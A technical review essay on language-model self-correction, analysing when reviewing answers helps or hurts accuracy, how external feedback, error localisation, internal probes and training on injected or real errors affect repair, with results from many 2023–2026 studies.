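Reviewing its answers raises a model's accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and b is the share of right answers it spoils. A model that starts at 50% gains if f is greater than b. At GPT-3.5's 75.9% on GSM8K, f has to be more than about three times b, and at GPT-4's 95.5%, more than about 21 times b. Even if GPT-4 had repaired every wrong answer, it would have lost accuracy by spoiling more than 4.7% of the right ones. In the experiment, it went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round, so it must have spoiled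 at least eight. It had only nine wrong answers to repair.

Rearranging the inequality gives a < f/(f + b). If f and b stay constant, repeated review moves accuracy towards f/(f + b) wherever it starts. The same kind of review can therefore help a weak model that starts below this value and harm a strong one that starts above it. The same formula gives the share of steps on track in the two-state model of error compounding, with f as the recovery rate and b as the error rate.

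Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often 29 models with publicly available weights corrected their wrong answers and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5% for the larger model. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose 25.5 points from 17%, while the larger model's fell about one point from 89%, because a much larger share of the smaller model's initial answers were wrong.

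Across the whole study, accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Zhang also tested the wording of the review instruction by giving 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions with five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Pressing the models to change their answers led them to change more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

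The inequality also shows how good a model must be at detecting errors. If a reviewer flagged 90% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones, then among 1,000 answers from a model with 95.5% accuracy, it would flag about 41 wrong answers and 48 right ones. If it then replaced every flagged answer, it would have to correct at least as many answers as it spoiled to break even.

Revision can be limited to the answers it is likely to improve. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict whether a revision would help, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% before revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when a classifier selected which answers to revise. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B improved from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang describes the classifier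 results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show in every case that the test questions were separate from those used for tuning.

These classifiers also learn from labelled answers to the same task, so they add task-specific training in error detection, outside the language model. Zhang did not test whether a classifier trained on one task works on another, so the success on BoolQ is little evidence on whether language models can correct their errors in general.

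### Gains that are not corrections

A model can be marked wrong because the scoring software can't find its answer. For example, the software counts a response as wrong if it reaches its length limit before stating an answer. If the revised response is shorter and states the answer, accuracy rises, although the model may have already worked out the right answer in its first response.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated the effect of formatting from real changes of answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, review raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B by 14.5 points. Of that gain, 13.8 points came from questions where the first answer was unreadable and the second was readable, and less than one point came from changes between two readable answers. Some of the unreadable answers might have been wrong, so the researchers also made the model choose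 an option letter immediately, based on the reasoning it had already written before and after review. The gain fell to 5.3 points. Formatting therefore explains most of the improvement, but perhaps not all of it.

The same problem can make review look harmful. Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.8 points on GSM8K when the prompts often caused its revised answers to be cut off. It gained one point with better prompts and more room to answer. In both cases, changes from one readable answer to another had almost no effect on the score.

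Unlike GPT-3.5 in 2023, which spoiled right answers, the models with 4 to 12 billion weights hardly ever changed a readable answer on most of the question-answering tests, so their f and b were both close to zero. They changed more answers on short factual questions from TriviaQA, with a small gain. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion weights, changed more of their answers, usually for the worse. All these models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the results may not apply to models that think at length before answering. Two much larger models showed the same pattern, but between 22% and 49% of their first answers were unreadable, so the answers left to compare are rather unrepresentative.

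Some of the large gains in other studies look suspicious in this light. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K in Zhang's study, but it started at 17.4%. The same model's first answers scored 81.6% on GSM8K in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, the 2025 benchmark of correction methods also called CorrectBench. Differences in sampling can't explain a gap that large. The model's first answers in Zhang's study were probably poorly prompted, cut short or hard to read, so a second attempt could easily recover many points.

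The most striking result in CorrectBench has a similar problem. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the *Self-Refine* method raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The models' first answers averaged less than that, which again suggests a fault in the prompts or the scoring. The method's gains of five to eight points on three mathematics tests are harder to dismiss, but CorrectBench used only about 100 questions per test and did not compare the methods with a majority vote.

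CorrectBench also measured repair and spoiling rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its draft. On HotpotQA, this repaired 52.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. On AQUA, a mathematics test, it repaired 36.0% and spoiled 8.0%. CorrectBench presents these rates as evidence that correction is effective. But Claude's first answers were already right 88.3% of the time on HotpotQA and 81.3% on AQUA, so the inequality gives a net gain of only about 0.2 points on each. The rates on GPQA were no better, at 31.6% and 8.1%, but they imply a gain of about 19 points because only 32.3% of Claude's first answers were right.

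### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

In recent models, review improves accuracy most clearly on satisfiability (SAT) puzzles. Stav and colleagues tested five models on these puzzles and on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy percentages before and after review.

| Model | SAT, first | SAT, revised | BBEH choice, first | BBEH choice, revised |
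|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

All five models improved on SAT. On the multiple-choice questions, two got slightly worse, and only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made statistically significant gains. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74% of its wrong answers on SAT and kept all of its right ones. On the multiple-choice questions, it corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy there barely changed because it had started with many more wrong answers than right ones.

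In SAT, checking an answer is much easier than producing a correct one, because the model only has to substitute the assignment's values into the formula. Kamoi and colleagues identified the same advantage in a game where players combine four numbers to make 24, since checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. Checking can also be easier when an answer separates into parts. A model asked to name politicians born in New York can check the birthplace of each person on its list, and each check is easier than writing the whole list.

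Most tasks are less convenient. To check a proof written in ordinary language, a reader may need nearly as much mathematical skill as its author. A model that misremembers a date may misremember it again when it checks. In such cases the model has no better grounds for judging the answer than it had for giving it. (Even when a good check exists, models can miss errors in their own text that they would catch in someone else's.)

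Stav and colleagues looked for this pattern within BBEH, which contains many types of task. They had two other language models rate how easy it was to check an answer to each type. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from review. How much reasoning a task needed also correlated with the gain, at 0.54. Tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, showed little gain or a loss. The ratings are only the opinions of language models, but the pattern matches the SAT results and what Kamoi and colleagues found in earlier studies.

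Their study did not compare review with repeated sampling, so it can't show that reviewing an answer is better than trying again. Suppose a model makes two independent attempts at each SAT puzzle, and a perfect checker picks a correct assignment if either attempt produced one. A model with first-try accuracy a would then succeed with probability 1 − (1 − a)². Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 93.6% by reviewing, compared with a calculated 94.1% for two attempts. The figures were 92.7% and 95.4% for DeepSeek V3.1, and 82.9% and 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Only Mistral Large did clearly better by reviewing, at 65.0% compared with 57.3%. The calculation somewhat overstates the success of repeated sampling, because real attempts are not independent: a model that fails a puzzle once is more likely to fail it again.

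Still, the comparison suggests that models reviewing their answers to SAT problems could tell correct assignments from wrong ones. They rarely replaced a correct assignment, which they would often have done if they had tried again without checking. It is less clear that they learned anything from a wrong assignment that helped them find a correct one.

These results also count against Huang and colleagues' explanation for the failures of 2023. They suggested that a well-trained model with a good prompt should already give its best answer at the first attempt, so asking it to review that answer can only distract it. This can't be true of tasks where a complete answer makes a new check possible, such as testing whether an assignment satisfies a formula.

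The SAT results are encouraging but limited evidence that models can correct their errors in general. The models improved when simply asked to revise, with no examples of corrected SAT puzzles in the prompt. They applied their existing ability to evaluate formulas to their own output. But they seem able to correct themselves only where they have a reliable way to check their answers, and many tasks where people want self-correction don't provide one.

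### Feedback from outside the model

External feedback can provide a check that the model lacks. If the check never rejects a right answer, and the model revises only when the check rejects something, then b is zero and the inequality becomes (1 − a)f > 0. Any repair then raises accuracy, however good the model was initially. The answer key had this effect in the early experiments, but those results were misleading because nobody has an answer key in ordinary use. Programmers do have tests and compilers, which can provide external feedback.

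Even with such feedback, the model still has to locate the mistake or work out how to fix it. A program's error message often gives the line where the program stopped, although the mistake may be earlier. A proof checker such as Lean identifies the invalid step, but the model has to find a valid replacement.

Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models can improve their answers when they have reliable external feedback. In CorrectBench, the Reflexion method lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points without tools but raised it by 3.4 points with them. Tools don't guarantee a gain, since CRITIC, another method that uses them, lowered average accuracy there by nine points.

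External checks can also miss errors. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test includes. The risk is greater when the model writes the tests itself, as in *Reflexion*. If it wrongly thinks that "numbers from 1 to 10" excludes 10, its program and its tests may contain the same mistake. Running the tests then shows how the program behaves, but not whether that is what the user wanted. Proof checkers have a similar limit, because they can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem was translated correctly into formal language.

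### Whether this counts as self-correction

One can object that a model that needs a test or a proof checker isn't correcting itself, because the tool detects the error and the model just tries again until its answer passes. On this view, success with external feedback shows only that f is above zero, which few people doubted. It doesn't show that the model can detect its own errors, which was the ability in dispute. Huang and colleagues restricted their claim to intrinsic self-correction for this reason.

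One reply is that people rely on external feedback too. Programmers run their code, accountants check their figures against bank statements, and mathematicians send their proofs to colleagues. Few people can reliably find their own mistakes by rereading, but we still say they can correct themselves. Kamoi and colleagues count correction with tools as self-correction, as long as a language model does the revising.

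This reply is convincing about usefulness, since someone who wants working software has little reason to care whether the model or the compiler found the bug. It is less convincing as evidence of a general ability, because people also choose what to check. An accountant who sees a surprising total, for example, decides to look at the bank statement. If experimenters run the tests and paste the failures into the prompt, they have made that decision for the model. A model that suspects a problem, picks a suitable test and interprets the result has done a good part of the detection itself, even though it used a tool.

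A fair comparison also lets the model use the tool for its first answer when that is possible. Kamoi and colleagues criticize RARR because it searches for evidence only after the model has answered. The model could have used the same search engine to write a better first answer, so the improvement doesn't show that revising was necessary. This objection doesn't apply to running the model's code, because there is nothing to run until the model has written it.

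The broad definition makes correction look much more general, since a model with a search engine, a compiler and a calculator can check a very wide range of work. But the range still depends on which checks exist. A model can fix a program by running it, but it has no comparable test for a legal strategy or a five-year forecast, where feedback may arrive years later or never.

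## Noticing an error and repairing it

A model that reviews a wrong answer and leaves it wrong may have missed the mistake, or may have noticed it but been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested noticing and fixing separately. They had Google's PaLM 2 reason step by step through five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, ordering items from clues, working out nested arithmetic and closing brackets. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except in the bracket puzzles, where a program did.

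Five models then had to name the first wrong step in each trace or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, but was right only 52.9% of the time. Annotators with no special training almost always agreed on where the mistakes were, so the mistakes weren't subtle. Asking a model about every step separately led it to reject more traces that had no mistakes, probably because each extra question gave it another chance to wrongly report one.

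To test repair, Tyen and colleagues cut off PaLM 2's faulty traces just before the first wrong step, gave the model up to eight tries to write a different step, and let it finish from there. This corrected 18 to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step corrected only 5 to 22%. They concluded that finding mistakes was the main obstacle. It wasn't the only one, because more than half of the wrong answers on every puzzle stayed wrong even when the model was given the true location of the mistake.

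Models have since become much better at finding mistakes. The table gives the percentage of traces that four models judged correctly on the same puzzles, from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only one is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o3 is also a reasoning model.

| Model | Brackets | Ordering | Arithmetic | Tracking | Word sorting |
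|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

The reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better on brackets and word sorting but hardly any better on arithmetic and tracking, so reasoning training doesn't explain all of the progress since 2023. The table somewhat understates GPT-4's ability because GPT-4 judged each trace in one pass. It reached 90.7% on tracking when it reasoned about every step separately. PaLM 2 wrote all the traces, so the scores measure how well these models find another model's mistakes, not their own.

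Tyen and colleagues also tested whether finding mistakes carries over between tasks. They fine-tuned a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in four of the puzzles, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each puzzle. On four of the five, it beat the larger model, which had seen only three examples in its prompt. On brackets, for example, the smaller model's accuracy was 33.6% and the larger model's was 11.0%. None of these scores came near the 60 to 70% that the researchers estimated was needed for worthwhile repairs. Still, this is early evidence that a model can learn to find mistakes on some tasks and use the skill on another, at least when the tasks have the same format.

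### Hints about where the mistake is

Li tested location hints on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, with less success. GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of its 168 wrong answers without a hint and 26 with one. Of its 148 wrong answers, Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 without a hint and 19 with one. According to the paper's abstract, hints hurt all three models, but in its results DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30 wrong answers without a hint and 8 with one, too few cases to draw a conclusion from.

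These hints were the models' own guesses, whereas Tyen and colleagues used the true locations of the errors. A wrong guess can do harm by drawing the model's attention to a correct step. Tyen and colleagues also removed the wrong step, while Li's models still had the whole faulty solution in context.

To help separate these explanations, we can use an experiment from *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026). Theron left the wrong step in place and added an accurate hint, "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", where k was the step's number. The share of continuations reaching the right answer rose from 13.4% to 35.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.0% to 43.0% for Phi-4. An accurate location can therefore help even when the mistake is still visible, so bad guesses are the likelier reason for Li's result.

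Li's figures also show that a model can repair an error without detecting it. Claude judged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions to be incorrect, yet repaired 43, so it must have repaired at least 28 that it had approved when asked about them separately. It probably just solved the problem again and got a different answer. GPT-3.5 did the reverse, flagging 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and repairing 45. (Li ran the detection test only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%.)

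DeepSeek was the most accurate of the three models but repaired the smallest share of its errors without a hint. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to repair than a slip in arithmetic. This is plausible, but DeepSeek's repair rate is based on only 30 errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 35%.

### Confidence while writing

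Theron mainly wanted to know whether models notice their mistakes as they make them. Four ordinary models with 7 to 15 billion weights solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step they stated how confident they were that everything so far was right. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, then used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first error in 2,017 faulty solutions. (On a separate set with human labels, Claude had picked the exact step in 85% of faulty solutions.)

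The models' stated confidence hardly changed when they made these errors. It averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model, at the step containing the first mistake. It fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of Llama's errors and fewer than 2% of the other models' errors.

Theron then changed the confidence stated at the step containing the error and had the models continue. Setting it to 10% instead of 95% raised the share of correct final answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. Also telling the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence was below 50% brought the best result to 38.5%. The models could therefore act on doubt that the experimenter supplied.

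Doubt also did damage when the step was correct. With the extra instruction, a false 10% rating cost Llama 22.8 points compared with a 95% rating. Suppose a monitor flags suspicious steps, and a share π of its flags are right. If doubt gains G points after a wrong step and loses L points after a right one, using the monitor pays only when

π > L / (G + L)

A model can't become good at correcting itself just by flagging more of its answers, because enough of those flags have to be right. For Llama without the extra instruction, G was 10.2 and L was 13.0, so at least 56% of the flags would have to be right. With the instruction, the threshold was 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 81% for Mistral-7B.

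Theron concludes that self-correction fails mainly because models don't monitor themselves well during generation. The evidence for poor monitoring is strong, but repair was weak too. Even when the wrong step was pointed out, the models finished with a wrong answer in at least 57% of cases, on problems they could sometimes solve. The cause of the poor monitoring is unclear. A model may be unable to judge the step, or it may favor what it has just written. It may also register doubt internally that doesn't affect the confidence percentage it states.

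### A warning signal inside the model

The last possibility has some support. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a chain of thought would lead to a wrong answer. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

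The probe scored 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.72 and 0.85 on held-out problems for four other models. When asked to rate its confidence from one to five, the model averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. The probe scored 0.79 using only the activations at the first reasoning step, while a classifier given only the words of that step scored 0.59.

Part of this signal may reflect how hard a problem is, because a probe can score well by recognizing problems that the model usually fails, without detecting any particular mistake. To check this, the researchers compared right and wrong traces on the same problem. In four ordinary models, wrong traces scored higher by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.54 to 0.69. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the comparison covered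 just 14 problems and found no significant difference. So the signal probably reflects some awareness of individual errors, but much less than the figure of 0.95 suggests.

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal in four ways:

- They steered the model, which means changing its activations along a chosen direction as it writes, to remove the pattern associated with errors. Accuracy rose by at most four points, and strong steering lowered the 3B model's accuracy by six.
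- They used the probe to choose among 12 answers from the 3B model. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
- They had the model revise the answers that the probe flagged, without improving accuracy.
- They copied activations from a right trace into a new attempt. Accuracy fell, in one setting to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", although they did not try training a model to act on it.

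Better detection would not have helped the revisions much. When the models were asked to revise only the answers that were actually wrong, accuracy rose from 60% to 61% for the 3B model and from 70% to 71% for a 7B model. The 3B model thus repaired only about one in 40 of its wrong answers, and the 7B model about one in 30. Yet when the 3B model made three separate attempts at each problem, at least one was right 73% of the time, so it could evidently solve some of the problems whose answers it failed to fix by revising.

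### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to correct it, or may have the ability but not use it. Ken Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to separate these cases by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3". In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's error but ends its own reply without correcting the error there.

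If A_user is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in the user's message, and A_reply is the share after the same error in its own reply, then

blind spot = 1 − A_reply / A_user

A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. Dividing by A_user, the 80% here, is meant to exclude errors that the model doesn't know how to fix. If A_user is zero, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero.

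Tsui tested 14 ordinary open-weight models on three sets of errors: trivial questions with an obviously wrong answer, grade-school problems with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and harder mathematics with genuine errors from other language models. The average blind spot was 64.5%. On puzzles about logic and object tracking, the average was 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, and reasoning models had a small one or none.

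The two versions differ in more than the apparent author of the error. The model begins a new reply after a user's message, but it would normally stop after writing "The answer is 3" itself. The blind spot may therefore partly be a habit of stopping once there is an answer, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) provides some evidence that the apparent author matters. It reports that presenting a model's claim as someone else's led to more corrections than telling the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning. That study had only 30 cases per setting.

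Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. With its reasoning mode on, it scored 89.4%. So the model could repair most of these errors once something made it continue. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the result doesn't show how many right answers "Wait" would lead the model to change to wrong ones. Theron's experiments suggest that the number could be large.

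Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error in both versions and averaged the differences, which gave a direction that represents whether the text belongs to the user or to the model. Steering the model towards the "user" end made it correct more of the errors in its own reply, while steering in a random direction generally had little effect. A direction computed from the grade-school problems also worked on the other two sets, so it wasn't specific to one kind of problem. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, which suggests that the word works in some other way.

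These experiments are good evidence that ordinary models fail to correct many errors that they could correct. However, someone other than the model had written the errors into its reply.

### Injected errors and a model's own

Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they could have caught. The models might be unable to catch the rest, or they might need a different prompt to do so.

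Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in an experiment on reasoning models. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, they inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning and let the models continue. In one case, the model carried the error through its reasoning to a total of $20, then gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning any mistake. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently like this in 55 to 78% of grade-school problems and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error more often, in 43% of these problems and 82% of a harder set.

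Phan and colleagues think the models detect the error without writing this down. The models also recovered silently on newly written problems, so memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. They did so even when the researchers hid the question. But when the reasoning went wrong without interference, the models rarely recovered. The reported shares imply that 0% to 11% of these chains of thought still led to a right answer, depending on the model and test.

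The same researchers extracted a direction associated with silent recovery and steered the models along it. Steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after injected errors from 77% to nearly 90%, but the gains on ordinary problems were mostly under four points. This result conflicts less with Yuan and colleagues' failed attempt at steering than the two papers' conclusions suggest, because the large gains came only with injected errors.

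One reason for the gap is that researchers often inject errors into problems that the model can already solve. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine of their reasoning models had answered correctly. The models recovered almost completely from false facts, wrong steps and random text, often after writing a phrase such as "Wait, no". When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning so that it contained fewer expressions of doubt, the models recovered less often. This shows that models can recover from errors on problems they know how to solve, but their own errors tend to occur on problems they don't know how to solve.

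Recovery also gets worse as tasks get harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary model, to right answers. The errors led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on academic questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of error varied between these tests, but changing a number in difficult multistep arithmetic led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. On the grade-school problems, the model usually carried on as if the error weren't there, which Jia and Mu count as bypassing the error rather than correcting it.

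A model's own error may come from something it learned incorrectly. If an experimenter inserts 58 as the answer to 17 × 4, a model that would normally write 68 can recompute the product and detect the conflict. A model that wrote 58 itself may well get 58 again when it checks. A model also assigns fairly high probability to the mistakes it writes, so they may stand out less than errors inserted by someone else.

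Models recover from some of their own errors. In Theron's experiment, 231 of the 2,017 solutions with an error (about 11%) still reached the right answer. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports much higher rates for agents, which recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in OSWorld, a set of tasks on a computer desktop, and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks. A typical recovery took two steps. But an agent that opens the wrong menu can see the result on the screen, so part of this recovery depends on external feedback.

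### Fine-tuning on 5,306 traces

If ordinary models can correct their errors but don't, a little training might be enough to bring out the ability. Unlike the common fine-tuning datasets, two datasets written by reasoning models are full of corrections. A typical example has 30 correction markers in one dataset and 170 in the other. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short traces from the dataset with 30. Over 98% of these traces were not about mathematics, mainly because the length limit excluded most of the mathematical ones.

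The blind spot fell by 76% on average across the three test sets, two of which are mathematical. On the grade-school problems it fell from 97.1% to 34.7%. Since A_user can't exceed 100%, a blind spot of 97.1% means the model had recovered from at most 2.9% of the errors in its own reply. After fine-tuning it recovered from 36.3%, so a decline in its ability to correct users, which would also shrink the blind spot, can't explain this result.

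This is some of the best evidence so far that correction can transfer. After training on traces from other subjects, the model corrected more errors in mathematics. This took far fewer examples than the 50,000 suggested by a participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion. The model already had the mathematical knowledge, and the training seems to have taught it to go back and check. It is unclear whether so few examples would help with a subject where it has less knowledge.

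The main weakness is that the tests used errors the model had not made itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* found that learning to correct such errors did not help a model correct its own. Tsui's traces may be better training material because they came from a reasoning model's ordinary output.

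## Training models on corrections

Training a model to correct mistakes requires examples of mistakes, which researchers can get in three ways. They can use a program to insert errors into correct solutions, which takes few resources and gives them exact control over the errors. They can collect a model's wrong answers, pair them with right ones, and train on a dataset that doesn't change during training. Or they can let the model make new mistakes throughout training and automatically check whether each attempt is correct.

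A dataset of a model's mistakes can become outdated during training because training changes the model. After some updates, it may have stopped making the mistakes in the dataset and started making others. For this reason, the imitation-learning method DAgger collects new corrections after every round.

### One wrong step and its correction

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* gives a clear example of a mistake written by a program. To compute 1234 × 5678, the correct solution multiplies 1234 by each digit and adds up the results. In one of these additions, the program replaces the right line with three lines:

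| Line | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|
| 9872 + 86380 = 106252 | No |
| Ah! I made a mistake | Yes |
| 9872 + 86380 = 96252 | Yes |

The wrong total has a carrying error. The leftmost column adds up to 9, and the program treated it as 10.

Fine-tuning reduces the logarithmic loss, added up over all the tokens in an example. Here each token's loss also has a multiplier m, which is 0 in the wrong line and 1 everywhere else:

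loss = −Σ m_t × log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

This is called masking. The model still reads the wrong line but learns only what to write after it. Without masking, training would make 106252 a more likely continuation of "9872 + 86380 =", so the model would learn the mistake along with the correction.

### Corrections in pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, included mistakes written by a program in the pretraining data, with good results. They trained models from scratch on artificial word problems that resemble grade-school mathematics. A problem might describe how many backpacks of each type there are at several schools, defining most of the numbers in terms of others, and ask for one of the totals. The arithmetic is simple, so the main difficulty is choosing what to work out next. The most common mistake is starting on a quantity before working out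 the ones it depends on.

At the start of each step, the program inserted a mistake of this kind with a fixed probability. It named a quantity that the model couldn't compute yet, added a marker meaning "go back", and continued with a valid step. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the tests, some of which used longer problems than any in training.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
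| Pretraining without mistakes | 91.8 |
| Pretraining, 20% chance of a mistake | 96.2 |
| Pretraining, 50% chance of a mistake | 97.5 |
| Pretraining without mistakes, then light fine-tuning at 20% | 85.2 to 92.9 |
| Pretraining without mistakes, then full fine-tuning at 20% | 96.9 |

On some of the longest problems, accuracy rose from 78% to about 94%. The comparison between the pretrained models is fair because they all trained on the same number of tokens. The models whose data included mistakes therefore trained on fewer problems.

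Masking was unnecessary in pretraining because the program chose each wrong quantity at random from many. Any particular wrong quantity was therefore usually less likely than a right one, so a model that writes the most likely continuation will still tend to choose correctly.

Light fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training this way on the same kind of correction data hardly helped, and the smallest versions made the model worse. Masking raised the smallest version's score from 85.2% to 90.5%. Full fine-tuning worked, but took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections should be part of pretraining.

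That advice may not apply to ordinary language models. The models it was based on had not been trained on any corrections before fine-tuning, whereas the internet text used to pretrain ordinary models contains many. This earlier exposure could be why 5,306 traces were enough to change how Llama-3.1-8B responded to injected errors.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in pretraining came from correcting mistakes. Models trained with a 20% chance of a mistake went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. On the longest problems, that is enough to account for the whole gain if about half of these corrections rescued an answer that would otherwise have been wrong. But Ye and colleagues also tried fake mistakes, in which the program took a later step of the solution and inserted it too early, without checking whether it was actually wrong at that point. With a 10% chance of a mistake, the fake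 ones gave an average accuracy of 95.5% and the real ones 94.9%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning more about the right order of steps, which would prevent mistakes instead of repairing them. (At 50%, fake mistakes lowered accuracy to 74.6%.)

### Mistakes the model can't see

The same experiments also measured how a model's own mistakes differ from supplied ones. The researchers applied a probe to a model trained only on correct solutions, just after the text had named a quantity. The probe was about 99% accurate at detecting whether that quantity was ready to compute. But when the model itself had chosen a quantity too early, the probe detected the mistake only about 60% of the time.

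An earlier paper in the series, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2024), helps explain the gap. It found that many of the model's mistakes are systematic. The model tends to choose a quantity too early when its activations already wrongly represent that quantity as ready, sometimes before it has written the first step. Because its mistakes are concentrated where these representations are wrong, the same representations are a poor check on them.

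Ye and colleagues also had the model go back and try again whenever the probe detected a mistake. On some of the longest problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% for pretraining on corrections. They attribute the small gain to the probe's 1% error rate. The 60% figure seems a better explanation, because the probe only helps if it catches the mistakes the model actually makes.

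### Why injected errors failed in fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In the training data, 80% of solutions were correct and the rest had one to four injected errors. They also trained a second copy of each model only on correct solutions.

Training on corrections raised multiplication accuracy by less than five points. In Sudoku, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 by about ten points but had no effect on Gemma 3's. These gains aren't negligible, but the training data was made specifically for these tasks.

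To test what the models had learned, the researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and had the model continue. The error came either from the program or from the twin's ordinary work. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of the program's errors and 8% of the twin's. In multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of the program's errors and 20% of the twin's. Qwen2.5 had the highest rate for the twin's errors, flagging 78% in multiplication, but it corrected only 40% of the twin's errors there, compared with 99% of the program's.

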